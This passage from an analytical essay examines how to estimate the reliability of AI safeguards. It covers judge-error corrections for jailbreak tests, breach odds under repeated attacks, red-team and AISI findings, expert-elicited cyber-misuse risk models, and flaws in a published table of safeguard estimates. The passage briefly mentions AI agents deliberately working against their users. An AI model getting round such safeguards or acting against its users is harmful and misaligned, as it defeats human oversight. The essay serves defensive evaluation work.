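All these methods assume that the judge marks every reply correctly. A judge has two error rates. Its sensitivity is the share of harmful replies that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless replies that it passes. The rate of flagged replies is therefore

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

Solving this for the true rate gives

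true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction, which dates from 1978, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Suppose a judge with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity flags 30 of 1,000 replies as harmful. The corrected failure rate is (0.03 + 0.98 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.98 − 1), or about 1.1%. About 20 of the 30 flags would be false alarms.

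When failures are rare, the result depends heavily on the specificity. If it were 99%, the corrected rate would be 2.2%, and if it were 97%, the corrected rate would be zero. Testers have to estimate the specificity from replies that people have also marked. Suppose the judge passed 196 of 200 harmless replies (98%) and flagged 45 of 50 harmful ones (90%). Lee and colleagues' formula, which includes the uncertainty in both figures, gives a 95% interval from 0% to 3.5% for the failure rate. The upper end would still be about 3.0% with an unlimited number of attacks, so the testers need more marked replies, especially harmless ones. Lee and colleagues provide a procedure for dividing the marking between harmless and harmful replies.

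For a safeguard with few failures, it may be easier to have people check every flagged reply. If they confirm ten of the 30, dividing 10 in 1,000 by the sensitivity of 0.9 again gives an estimated failure rate of 1.1%, but false alarms no longer add uncertainty. Dividing Wilson's interval for 10 in 1,000 by 0.9 gives 0.6% to 2.0%. Including the uncertainty in the sensitivity would widen this interval somewhat.

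Checking the flagged replies does not reveal the failures that the judge missed. If a judge catches only 70% of harmful replies, 100 attacks without a flag provide only as much evidence as 70 with a perfect judge. The rule of three then gives an upper bound of 4.3% on the failure rate instead of 3%.

When testers compare two safeguards, a judge may make more mistakes on one system's style of reply than on the other's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises testers to check whether the judge performs equally well on both before using one set of human-marked replies for both. Its reporting checklist also covers whether the scores are corrected, how many replies people marked, and which sources of error the intervals include.

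Such reporting still seems to be uncommon. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes the status quo in AI evaluation as raw judge scores or no measure of uncertainty at all. The paper also raises the question of whether people would take account of well-calculated intervals when making decisions, but does not test this.

### Repeated attempts and the two uses of the beta

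An attacker can usually try more than once. If every attempt has a known 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one breach in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. If the target's breach rate is instead unknown and has the distribution Beta(0.5, 49.5), which also has a mean of 1%, the chance is about 43%.

A target with breach rate x withstands N attempts with probability (1 − x)^N. To average this over Beta(a, b), multiply it by the beta density, which raises the exponent of (1 − x) by N. The result has the shape of Beta(a, b + N), and the average is the ratio of the two distributions' scaling constants. It simplifies to a product with N factors:

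b/(a + b) × (b + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (b + N − 1)/(a + b + N − 1).

For Beta(0.5, 49.5), the chance that all 100 attempts fail is 49.5/50 × 50.5/51 × … × 148.5/149, or 0.574, so the chance of at least one breach is 43%. This is lower than the 63% for a fixed 1% success rate because each failed attempt makes it more likely that the target is strong. The chance of success is 1% on the first attempt but falls to 0.5/149, or 0.34%, after 99 failures.

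This effect is larger when the rates are more spread out. All the distributions in the table have a mean breach rate of 1%.

| Breach rate | At least one breach in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1% | 63% | Over 99.9% |
| Beta(5, 495) | 60% | 99.6% |
| Beta(0.5, 49.5) | 43% | 78% |
| Beta(0.1, 9.9) | 22% | 37% |

The 43% can mean two things. In one case, the beta describes belief about a single unknown rate. Suppose 1,000 companies install the same filter and each faces 100 attempts. They share one breach rate, so they do well or badly together. Under Beta(0.5, 49.5), the 90% range for the share of companies with a breach is under 1% to 98%. More testing would narrow this range.

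In the other case, the beta distribution describes real variation between targets. If the 1,000 companies have different filters, with rates drawn independently from the same distribution, the number of companies with a breach will probably be close to 430. More testing would show which filters are weak but would not reduce the variation between them. If an attacker tries a new, randomly chosen target each time, the chance of a breach in 100 attempts returns to 63%, because a failed attempt on one target gives no information about the next.

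Feng and colleagues use the beta distribution to model variation between harmful requests. They fit it to a small number of attempts per request, then predict what share of requests will get a harmful answer after many more attempts. Using 100 attempts per request, they predicted the share after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points according to their abstract, or 1.25 according to their introduction. A simpler method was off by 12.04 points.

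They also found that ranking attacks by their success rate on a single attempt can give the wrong order. When they compared two kinds of attack on the same model, the one that worked less often on the first attempt had succeeded on more requests after 15 attempts.

Their main formula approximates the product above by assuming a large number of attempts. It is accurate for the easily breached requests in their experiments but less accurate for a strong safeguard. For Beta(0.5, 49.5) and 100 attempts, it gives a 30% chance of a breach, while the exact product gives 43%. They provide a correction for such cases, and the exact product is also easy to compute.

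The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes tests of a language model using an automated search for weaknesses. In most domains, including cyber attacks and influence operations, individual attempts rarely worked, but the search eventually succeeded in most scenarios. For biological and chemical requests, it succeeded in fewer than half. The success rate per attempt was low partly because the search deliberately explores many dead ends, so that rate depends on how efficient the search was as well as how well the model resists attack.

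### Attackers who adapt

An interval applies only to the kinds of attack in the sample. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted distribution is specific to one set of requests and one combination of attacker, model and judge, so their predictions may fail if any of these change. Defences with low measured failure rates have later failed against attackers who adapted to them.

Some tests use a fixed list of attacks. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes running an internal set of single-message attack templates against the model. Such a test is easy to repeat and useful for comparing versions of a model. But a developer may have trained the model on similar attacks, and the templates don't change when the model refuses. xAI also gave outside testers early access to the model.

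Other tests let people work on a safeguard for weeks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that long collaboration with US and British government testers uncovered more complex weaknesses than single evaluations did. Anthropic gave the testers direct access to its classifiers' scores, which helped them refine their attacks. Real attackers would normally lack this information, so the testers' success rate may be higher than that of outsiders with the same skill and time. For a safety claim, overestimating attackers' success is better than underestimating it.

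Testers can also measure a safeguard's strength by how long it takes them to break it. According to Computer Weekly, AISI found a way around the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers took to find a universal jailbreak, a method that works across many harmful requests, rose from minutes to several hours over successive generations of models. A yes-or-no measure of whether a system can be broken would not show this improvement. Time is still an imperfect measure, because once one person finds an attack, others may be able to repeat it in minutes.

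Analysts can include some of this doubt by widening the distribution. Suppose a filter has a failure rate of 1% against the tested attacks, and an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that attackers will find an approach that works half the time. The expected failure rate is then 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%, or 10.8%. The analyst's judgements, the 20% and the 50%, contribute 10 of those 10.8 percentage points, so reducing the measured rate from 1% to 0.1% would lower the total only to 10.1%.

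### What estimates of very rare failures can add

A heavily used system may face so many attacks that even a tiny failure rate matters. At one failure in 10,000 attempts, a million attempts would produce about 100 harmful replies. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 independent attempts without a failure. A judge with a specificity of 99.9% would wrongly flag about 30 harmless replies in such a test, so people would have to check every flagged reply. How much confidence a developer needs before deployment is a question for the safety case.

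Extrapolation can reduce the number of attempts needed and help with some design decisions. Under Beta(0.5, 49.5), the chance of a breach is 9% after ten attempts and 43% after 100. A developer might therefore suspend accounts after ten suspicious attempts, although an attacker could open several accounts.

The further an analyst extrapolates, the more the answer depends on the shape of the beta distribution near zero, where there are hardly any data. A request with a true breach rate of one in 10,000 will withstand 100 attempts 99% of the time, so a test of that length can rarely distinguish it from a request that can't be breached. Beta(0.5, 49.5) implies that 57% of requests withstand 100 attempts but only 2% withstand 100,000. If the requests that withstood the first 100 were unbreachable, the figure at 100,000 would still be 57%. The 100-attempt results fit both possibilities about equally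 well. Feng and colleagues checked their predictions over a tenfold increase in attempts, which offers little support for extrapolating over a thousandfold increase.

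## Expert panels as the source of the distribution: two cyber risk models

Tests can show how often a filter stops the attacks that testers try, but not how many criminals will attack next year, how much damage they will do, or how much a future AI system will help them. Analysts often estimate these quantities with expert elicitation, a structured procedure for turning experts' judgements into probability distributions. Two recent cyber risk models use it, one to estimate the harm that criminals could cause with AI and the other to estimate how well a company's defences work.

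### A chain of risk factors

SaferAI, an organisation that studies AI risk, published the first model in December 2025. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, describe nine kinds of attack, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by states. For each, they multiply four factors:

expected yearly harm = attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per success.

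One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The team estimated that, without AI, 10 criminal groups each make 200 attempts a year, 6.4% of attempts succeed, and each success costs about $0.8 million. That comes to about $102 million in losses a year. These baseline figures come from government agencies, security firms and past cases, and a specialist reviewed them.

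The probability of success is itself the product of the probabilities of each step in the attack. An attacker has to get into the network, gain higher privileges, reach other machines and encrypt the data, and in the model the attack fails if any step fails. Experts estimate each step's probability assuming that the previous one succeeded. The model doesn't allow for partial success, such as a break-in that works but leaves traces that help the defenders later.

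No data directly show how AI changes these factors. The team therefore used two benchmarks, Cybench (a set of hacking puzzles) and BountyBench (a set of real software vulnerabilities). The team showed experts a task and asked what value a factor would have if criminals had full access to an AI system that could solve that task but nothing harder.

### The Delphi procedure

In a Delphi study, experts make estimates separately and anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and then estimate again. SaferAI used a variant called the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate). The experts discuss their first estimates but don't have to agree, and the analysts combine the second estimates mathematically.

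The team approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. For each factor, they gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. Experts who choose their own confidence level tend to be less overconfident than those asked for an interval at a set level, such as 90%.

With ten factors and five levels of AI capability, each expert had to make 50 such estimates per round. This takes weeks or months, so the team used human experts for only the ransomware model.

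The discussion matters because it can show that some apparent disagreement comes from misunderstanding the question. In an earlier pilot, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, told experts that a criminal group without AI has a 25% chance of creating and deploying malware. The experts put the chance at 30–35% with the AI models of the time and 40–65% with models that could solve the hardest tasks. Their estimates differed widely, and the team left out two experts' answers after asking them and learning that those two had misread the question.

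### Beta and PERT distributions

The team fitted a beta distribution to each expert's estimate of a probability. They chose it because its range is fixed, its shape is flexible and it is easy to update.

For the number of attackers and other quantities that can exceed 1, they used the PERT distribution, a beta distribution stretched over a different range. If a is now the lowest possible value, b the highest and m the most likely, then

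mean = (a + 4m + b) / 6.

The parameters of the underlying beta are 1 + 4(m − a)/(b − a) and 1 + 4(b − m)/(b − a), which always add up to 6. An expert can therefore express more confidence only by narrowing the range.

Suppose an expert thinks 12 groups is most likely, with a minimum of 4 and a maximum of 60. The mean is (4 + 4 × 12 + 60)/6, or 18.7, well above her best guess. Murray and colleagues note that experts find it easier to state a most likely value than a mean. To avoid the error of multiplying best guesses, the team fitted distributions and multiplied random draws from them.

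The PERT distribution gives zero probability to anything above b, although there is no natural limit on the number of attackers or the damage they do. A lognormal distribution would allow more extreme values. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, mention it as an alternative that they left out for simplicity. They also warn that their method probably underestimates the risk when rare disasters cause much of the harm, and advise modelling such disasters separately.

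### Why the model samples one expert at a time

In each run, the simulation picks one expert at random and uses only that expert's distributions. It draws a value for every factor, such as the number of attackers and the probability of success, and multiplies them.

Suppose one expert expects 10 groups to make 100 attempts each with a 2% success rate, which gives 20 successful attacks a year. A more pessimistic colleague expects 20 groups, 200 attempts each and a 4% success rate, which gives 160. Sampling one expert at a time gives 20 or 160, with a mean of 90. Sampling an expert separately for each factor gives 40 or 80 in three quarters of the runs, although neither expert believes those totals, and the mean falls to 67.5. This mixing doesn't account for the fact that an expert who is pessimistic about one factor is often pessimistic about the others.

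The method does not capture all such connections. Once the computer has picked an expert, it draws the factors independently from her distributions. But if she has underestimated criminals' skill, she may have underestimated several steps at once, as with the two pumps of the same model in a reactor. More criminals are also likely to try an attack that often works, and the team left out this link.

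### The results and their ranges

For the other eight models, SaferAI replaced the human panel with simulated experts. They gave the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 five invented professional profiles and asked it to estimate the factors as each of these people. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

In seven of the nine models, the best AI systems of late 2025 increased expected harm. Systems able to solve every benchmark task increased it further. The table shows the simulated experts' estimates for ransomware attacks on smaller companies, with the peak of each distribution followed by its 5th and 95th percentiles.

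| Factor | Best AI of late 2025 | AI that solves every task |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 12 (4 to 58) | 18 (5 to 64) |
| Attempts per group per year | 215 (71 to 588) | 250 (72 to 712) |
| Probability of success | 1.6% (0.4% to 15%) | 4.4% (1.3% to 18%) |
| Recovery cost per attack | $0.70m ($0.28m to $1.84m) | $0.76m ($0.38m to $1.53m) |
| Ransom per attack | $0.63m ($0.19m to $1.14m) | $0.63m ($0.22m to $1.28m) |
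| Total harm per year | $103m ($9m to $1.75bn) | $196m ($30m to $2.9bn) |

In the middle column, the 95th percentile of the total is about 200 times the 5th. Even this range covers only uncertainty about the average yearly harm. The harm in a particular year could fall outside it by chance.

The ratio drops to about 100 for the more capable AI, so the simulated experts were relatively more certain about a system that didn't exist than about current ones. The human experts' distributions developed heavier tails as the hypothetical AI became more capable, which seems more reasonable. Their estimates of the increase in harm were also much larger, sometimes by more than a factor of ten.

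In the two remaining models, espionage by states and ransomware against large companies, the best AI of 2025 appeared to reduce the harm. This was partly because the simulated experts expected AI tools to mislead skilled attackers or slow them down, and partly because of the shape of the experts' intervals. Suppose the baseline for the number of groups is the earlier PERT distribution, from 4 to 60 with a peak at 12. If a simulated expert keeps 12 as the best guess but gives a narrower, symmetrical range of 8 to 16, the mean falls from 18.7 to 12 and the expected harm falls by 36%.

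Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions. They consider the results more useful for comparisons, such as deciding which attacks to defend against first.

### Where a safeguard would enter the model

The model assumes that criminals have full access to the AI system's capabilities, because determined attackers can currently get around most safeguards. To include a safeguard, Murray and colleagues suggest multiplying by the probability that an attacker gets this access.

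The multiplication should apply only to the harm that AI adds, because criminals without access can still use their old methods. Suppose ransomware causes $100 million of harm a year without AI and $300 million with it. If 30% of attackers get access, the expected harm is 100 + 0.3 × 200, or $160 million. The safeguard removes 70% of the added harm but only 47% of the total.

A panel could put a beta distribution on the access probability. Beta(3, 7), for example, has a mean of 30% and a 90% range from 10% to 55%, so the harm would range from about $120 million to $210 million. A filter's measured block rate can't simply replace this estimate, because attackers can try repeatedly and share methods that work.

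Other interventions would lower the probability that a particular step succeeds. In this model, halving that probability for any necessary step halves the expected harm. Real attackers may find a way around the obstacle, which the model doesn't represent in detail.

### A model of a company's own defences

The second model concerns defenders. Shaffer and Voicu (2026), in *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, start from published estimates of how likely attackers are to exploit each known software vulnerability in the next 30 days. They then adjust these for the company's controls, such as firewalls:

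adjusted probability = published probability × (1 − control effectiveness).

The model converts the results into daily rates and adds them up across the company's machines. Managers can then compare how much each possible repair would reduce the total.

Shaffer and Voicu ask each expert for a median and a 90th percentile estimate of a control's effectiveness. A computer then searches for the beta distribution that matches both answers. For example, answers of 91% and 97% give roughly Beta(18, 2).

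This distribution has a 10th percentile of 81%, which follows entirely from the shape of the beta, since the expert never gave that figure. The lower end matters most for safety because it describes a control that works worse than expected. It would be better to also ask the expert for a low percentile and check whether the curve fits it.

Shaffer and Voicu average the experts' probability densities in a linear opinion pool. They make one pool with equal weights and another weighted by how experts rate their own expertise. They calculate the mean and median of each pool and use the lowest of the four values as the control's effectiveness.

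They acknowledge that arithmetic on these self-ratings isn't valid, because a rating of 4 doesn't mean twice as much expertise as a 2, and they call the weighting a practical compromise. They also acknowledge that using a single value discards the distribution's variance, and leave sampling from the full distribution for future work.

### When two experts disagree

Suppose the first expert's estimate is Beta(18, 2), with a mean of 90%, and a second expert's is Beta(4, 16), with a mean of 20%. Perhaps the first is thinking of known attacks and the second of new ones. An analyst could pool the two distributions, or average their parameters to get Beta(11, 9).

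| | Equal pool of the two | Beta(11, 9) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean effectiveness | 55% | 55% |
| Standard deviation | 36 points | 11 points |
| Probability of 40% to 70% | 2% | 83% |
| Probability below 30% | 43% | 1% |

Both methods give the same mean, but averaging the parameters turns a sharp disagreement into a fairly confident belief that neither expert holds. It also assigns almost no probability to the control being nearly useless, though one expert considers this likely.

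The difference persists after the analyst adds test data. Suppose the control stops eight of ten test attacks. Under Beta(11, 9), the estimate rises only to 63%. In the pool, the analyst updates each expert's distribution and gives more weight to the expert who predicted the result better. The first expert's weight rises from 50% to over 99%, and the pooled estimate rises to 86%.

In their text, Shaffer and Voicu describe finding a beta distribution that reflects each pool, but in the caption to their example they say that the pool remains a mixture. A single beta with the same mean and standard deviation as the pool would be about Beta(0.51, 0.42). It gives 78% after the same ten tests, so the choice between a single beta and a mixture affects the result.

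Using only the lowest central value discards even more information. With equal weights, that value is 55% in our example. If the second expert rates her expertise at 4 and the first rates his at 2, the weighted median falls to about 25%, which the model then uses as the control's effectiveness. The rule is cautious, but how cautious depends heavily on self-ratings that the model's designers don't consider valid numbers.

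A single value can also understate the risk when controls are similar. Suppose two controls share one unknown effectiveness, described by the equal pool. If both are assumed to be 55% effective, the chance that an attack passes both is 0.45 × 0.45, or 20%. Averaging over the pool gives 33%, because if one control is weak, so is the other.

The simplification may do little harm to rankings of repairs. Shaffer and Voicu drew 1,000 sets of values from the distributions of five controls and compared the resulting rankings with the one based on single values. The top five repairs stayed the same, and the rank correlation was 0.94, where 1 means identical order. But those distributions were worth at least 20 observations, while the pool in our example is worth about one, so the test doesn't show whether rankings would hold up when experts disagree strongly.

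The experts' distribution also has to compensate for undetected attacks, which are missing from the company's records. If a control stops every attack that it detects but misses 30% of all attacks, its log will show a 100% success rate. Shaffer and Voicu argue that the experts' prior keeps the estimate down, but this works only while the log is short. If the prior is Beta(14, 6), with a correct mean of 70%, 1,000 logged successes raise the estimate to 99.4%. Independent attack tests, which they also recommend, are a better remedy because the testers know how many attacks they sent.

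### How often experts' intervals contain the truth

If experts are well calibrated, their 90% intervals contain the true value 90% of the time, but in practice experts' intervals are usually too narrow. In *Managerial Miscalibration*, Ben-David, Graham and Harvey (2013) examined more than 13,000 stock market forecasts by senior financial executives. The executives' 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time.

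The way a question is asked can reduce experts' overconfidence. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues (2010) tested the four-part question that SaferAI later used. Across three studies of health experts and ecologists, the experts' 80% intervals contained the truth 68% of the time. They were still overconfident, but much less so than experts in most earlier research.

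If such intervals are centred correctly and the errors follow a normal distribution, those with a 68% hit rate should be about 1.3 times as wide, and those with a 36% hit rate about 2.7 times as wide. For a lognormal distribution, the same correction would raise an error factor of 3 to about 4 in the first case and about 20 in the second.

Training also reduces overconfidence without removing it. Alpert and Raiffa (1982), in *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors*, found that the true value lay outside people's 98% intervals about 40% of the time. After participants saw their results, this fell to about 20%, still ten times the intended 2%.

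Another approach is Roger Cooke's method, which weights experts by how well they answer additional questions to which the analysts know the answers. Experts whose intervals are both accurate and narrow get more weight, and poor performers may get none. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross Validation for the Classical Model of Structured Expert Judgment*, tested the method on questions they hadn't used to set the weights. It beat equal weighting in 26 of 33 studies on a measure that combines accuracy and narrowness. However, most of the gain came from narrower distributions, and equal weighting was better calibrated. This is a reason for caution in safety estimates, where an interval that is too narrow can do more damage than one that is too wide.

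Neither cyber model uses performance weights. SaferAI gives every expert the same chance of selection, and Shaffer and Voicu rely on self-ratings. A company could do better by asking its experts to predict the results of recent attack tests before revealing them, then giving more weight to the more accurate experts.

SaferAI checked whether experts who were far from the group's average gave wider intervals, as they should if they take the other experts' views seriously. For individual experts, the correlation between distance from the average and interval width ranged from 0.08 to 0.8, with a mean of 0.38. This check measures agreement with the group rather than accuracy, and Murray and colleagues point out that all the experts might be far from the truth.

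The tests of simulated experts have a similar limitation. In the ransomware model, the simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower. The simulated estimates also varied less than the human ones, perhaps because five profiles of one language model don't provide five independent opinions.

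In other tests, Murray and colleagues found that the simulated experts could judge the difficulty of hacking tasks and responded sensibly when the attacker or the defences became stronger. The simulated experts' answers also resembled those of one of two groups of human experts. None of these tests measured how often a simulated expert's 90% interval contains the truth. To find out, researchers would have to ask for intervals on many questions with known answers that the language model hadn't seen in training.

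## A table of AI safeguards filled in by judgement

Researchers have tested language models this way in other fields. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) asked models for 95% credible intervals on population statistics, and far fewer than 95% of the intervals contained the true value. *LLMs are Overconfident* (2025) found a similar failure on rough estimation problems. As the models' stated confidence rose, the share of intervals that contained the answer often levelled off well below the stated level. Both papers corrected the intervals using questions with known answers.

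Nobody has such answers for most AI safeguards, but companies still have to choose between them. The Delegation Risk Framework, an online guide to the risks of handing tasks to AI systems, has a table of estimates. According to its *About This Site* page, Ozzie Gooen wrote the guide's roughly 100,000 words in a few days with substantial help from Claude. The site gives no publication date. A copy stored on 31 December 2025 describes its formulas and numbers as "illustrative, not validated".

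The Delegation Risk Framework's *Estimates Registry* sets out the format. Each entry should have a point estimate, a distribution, a confidence label, a source and the date of its last review. There are four labels:

- High: substantial data or expert consensus supports the figure.
- Medium: the figure is reasonable but may change with new data.
- Low: the figure is an educated guess or an extrapolation.
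- Speculative: the figure is a placeholder, not yet suitable for decisions.

Gooen objects that single figures encourage overconfidence, hide which uncertainties matter most, and leave no way to improve the estimates. He calls his own estimates "hypotheses to be tested" and asks researchers to check them against incident records and expert panels.

The Delegation Risk Framework's *Mitigation Effectiveness* lists the safeguards, but its entries have no source or review date. The table below shows six of these entries, and its last column shows the interval that each beta distribution actually gives.

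| Safeguard | Label | Distribution | Printed 90% interval | Interval from the beta |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing (keeps damage inside a closed environment) | High | Beta(95, 5) | 86% to 99% | 91% to 98% |
| Automated tests, for failures they cover | High | Beta(90, 10) | 77% to 97% | 85% to 94% |
| Human review | Medium | Beta(85, 15) | 72% to 94% | 79% to 90% |
| Output filter (blocklists and patterns) | Medium | Beta(60, 40) | 45% to 74% | 52% to 68% |
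| AI verifier (a second model that checks the first) | Low | Beta(70, 30) | 54% to 84% | 62% to 77% |
| Red team (people who look for weaknesses) | Low | Beta(50, 50) | 35% to 65% | 42% to 58% |

### Two ranges for one estimate

The printed intervals are about twice as wide as the ones the distributions give. For human review, the printed range of 72% to 94% roughly fits Beta(24, 4.4), which is equivalent to 28 pseudo-observations instead of 100. The AI verifier's range would fit 24 pseudo-observations, and the red team's about 29.

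The difference could change a decision. Suppose a company will rely on human review only if it catches at least 80% of errors. The chance that it falls short is about 9% under Beta(85, 15) and about 23% under Beta(24, 4.4).

Probably nobody calculated the printed intervals. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Trust Calibration* lists a 90% interval of 67% to 99% for Beta(9, 1), but the site's calculator, *Trust Updater*, gives the correct 72% to 99%. The two parameters of every beta distribution in the safeguards table add up to 100. Gooen or Claude seems to have used each percentage and its complement, such as 85 and 15, as the parameters and chosen the interval separately.

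If so, the printed interval records their beliefs better, but a simulation uses only the beta. The site's own guidance, the Delegation Risk Framework's *Expert Elicitation Guide*, would have led to a much weaker distribution. It turns a stated range of 70% to 90% into roughly Beta(6, 2), which is worth eight observations. The beta for human review is worth 100 observations, although its printed range is almost the same width.

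Even the wider interval omits conditions that Gooen lists next to it. He estimates that rushing lowers reviewers' catch rate by 30%, which would reduce 85% to about 60%, or to 55% if he means percentage points. Both are well below the printed minimum of 72%.

*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026), a paper on safeguards for AI agents, cites a test in which a layer of hand-written rules missed 52.9% of the cases it should have caught. The layer's catch rate of about 47% is inside the printed interval for output filters but outside the one from Beta(60, 40). This is some evidence for the wider interval, but it comes from only one test in a different setting.

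### Labels without numerical effect

The AI verifier's catch rate is labelled low confidence, human review's medium and sandboxing's high, but all three distributions have 100 pseudo-observations. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Risk Calculator* takes a beta distribution for each probability and a lognormal for each amount of damage, and has no input for the confidence label. It therefore gives an educated guess the same weight as an estimate based on substantial data.

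The Delegation Risk Framework's *Probability Priors* applies the "speculative" label, which doesn't appear in the safeguards table, to the probability that an AI agent deliberately works against its user's intentions. The distribution is Beta(8, 50), which has a mean of 14% and the weight of 58 observations, even though it is a placeholder "not yet suitable for decisions".

An analyst could easily turn the labels low, medium and high into numbers by treating them as priors worth 10, 50 and 200 observations, which Gooen elsewhere calls weak, moderate and strong. The AI verifier would then have a Beta(7, 3) distribution, with the same mean of 70% but a 90% interval from 45% to 90%.

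Suppose a company plants 20 known errors and the verifier catches only eight.

| Weight given to the original estimate | Prior | Mean after 20 trials | 90% interval after 20 trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, as in the printed beta | Beta(70, 30) | 65% | 58% to 72% |
| 24, to fit the printed interval | Beta(16.8, 7.2) | 56% | 44% to 68% |
| 10, for a low label | Beta(7, 3) | 50% | 35% to 65% |

With the printed beta, five sixths of the information in the result comes from a guess, and the observed rate of 40% lies far outside the final interval. *When Do LLM-Elicited Priors Help?* (2026) warns that overly narrow priors bias the results in ways that are hard to audit.

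Language models can translate verbal confidence into weight when asked. In an experiment in *LLM-Prior* (2025), a model read descriptions of a coin and chose a beta distribution for the chance of heads. It gave Beta(1, 1) when the description contained no information, Beta(5, 5) for a coin believed to be fair, and Beta(18, 2) when the description conveyed high confidence. Adding each pair of parameters gives weights of 2, 10 and 20.

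### Three layers and the 98.2% claim

Gooen's main example combines human review, the AI verifier and the output filter. They miss 15%, 30% and 40% of errors, so if they fail independently, all three miss 0.15 × 0.30 × 0.40, or 1.8%, of them. He concludes that together they reduce risk by 98.2%.

The layers may share blind spots, a form of the common-cause failure that disables redundant pumps. Suppose one error in twenty gets past every layer, perhaps because it looks like correct work to people and programs alike. For human review to miss 15% on average, it must then miss (0.15 − 0.05)/0.95, or 10.5%, of the other errors. The same calculation gives 26.3% for the verifier and 36.8% for the filter. The share of errors that gets through is

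0.05 + 0.95 × 0.105 × 0.263 × 0.368 = 0.06.

Although each layer is as good on average as before, about 6% of the risk remains, more than three times the claimed 1.8%. Five of those six percentage points come from the shared blind spot, so improving the layers' performance on other errors would hardly help. Given only the three catch rates, the remaining risk could be anywhere from zero to 15%. It would be 15% if the verifier and filter caught only errors that the reviewers also catch.

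Gooen notes directly below the 98.2% figure that real safeguards have correlated failures. In the Delegation Risk Framework's *Common Mistakes*, he warns that three verifiers that each catch 90% of errors might catch only 92% together, not 99.9%. The framework's *Entanglements* gives 95% for three such layers. Both figures are illustrations, not measurements. The table also includes a recommended penalty of up to 30% on the AI verifier's catch rate, in case it shares weaknesses with the model it checks, but the 98.2% figure doesn't include this penalty. Applying the average penalty of 15% would raise the remaining risk to 2.4%.

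He offers a formula for correlated layers, which adds up what each one catches:

extra share caught = catch rate × share not yet caught × (1 − correlation)^i,

where i is the number of earlier layers. With a correlation of 0.5, the three layers leave 8.3% of the risk. If we list them in reverse order, starting with the filter, they leave 20.5%. The order shouldn't matter when every layer checks every error, and 20.5% is impossible if human review alone leaves only 15%.

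Measurements suggest that automated safeguards are often correlated. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* describes an earlier test of seven defences against jailbreaks on one language model. In all 15 measurable pairs, the two defences tended to miss the same attacks, with correlations from 0.30 to 0.75. Even at 0.30, the AI verifier and output filter would both miss about 19% of errors, compared with 12% if they were independent. Nearly all the correlations disappeared among attacks of similar difficulty. This suggests that some attacks were hard for every defence, although the researchers concluded that their data could not identify the cause.

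Using the same model for several jobs makes the problem worse. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) considers software that one family of models writes, defends and tests. The defender misses any flaw in the models' shared blind spot, and the tester never looks for it. The measured catch rate would be too high because the test set would lack the errors that all the models miss.

A company can check for shared failures by running the same errors through every layer. The Delegation Risk Framework's *Modeling Approaches* recommends dividing the share of errors that every layer misses by the product of the layers' separate miss rates, and distrusting results from fewer than 1,000 cases. In our example, every layer would miss about 60 of 1,000 errors with the blind spot and 18 without it. With 100 errors, the expected numbers are about six and two, and chance could easily hide that smaller difference.

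The same assumption affects the site's cost comparison, which uses single figures instead of distributions. Human review costs $3,000 a month and removes 85% of risk, so Gooen puts it at $35 per percentage point. An output filter costs $100 and removes 60%, or $1.67 per point. But if the company already has the filter, even independent reviewers can remove only 85% of the remaining 40%. That is 34 percentage points at $88 each, and the cost per point would be higher if reviewers tended to miss the same problems as the filter.

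### The track-record slip

Companies can update the framework's estimates with their own experience. Gooen uses the standard beta rule for this, but then makes a mistake when converting the result into risk. He multiplies the original risk by

prior mean reliability / posterior mean reliability.

Suppose a component's estimated reliability rises from 90% to 99.5%. The formula multiplies the risk by the ratio of the reliabilities, 90/99.5, which lowers it by about 10%. But the harm comes from failures, which have dropped from 10% of tasks to 0.5%, so the correct multiplier is the ratio of the failure rates, 0.5/10, or 0.05. A risk of $1,000 a month should fall to $50, and the formula gives about $905.

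If the prior reliability is 90%, the formula can't reduce the risk by more than 10%, even after a perfect record. It also understates the effect of a drop in reliability, which is the more dangerous error. If reliability falls from 90% to 70%, the failure rate triples, but the formula raises the risk by only 29%.

This mistake is easy to overlook because high reliabilities look similar. In another of Gooen's examples, a system with the prior Beta(900, 100) completes 990 of 1,000 new tasks. Its estimated reliability rises from 90% to 94.5%, and he comments that the estimate "barely moved". But the expected failure rate falls from 10% to 5.5%, so the risk almost halves.

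*Probability Priors* has a different formula with the opposite problem. For a general language model, the prior failure rate is Beta(8, 80), with a mean of 9.1%. After 100 successes and two failures, the formula gives 10/190, or 5.3%. This is a sound estimate of the new failure rate, but the site calls it a multiplier. An analyst who used it as one would multiply 9.1% by 5.3% and get 0.48%, about one eleventh of the correct figure.

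### Whether such tables should be published

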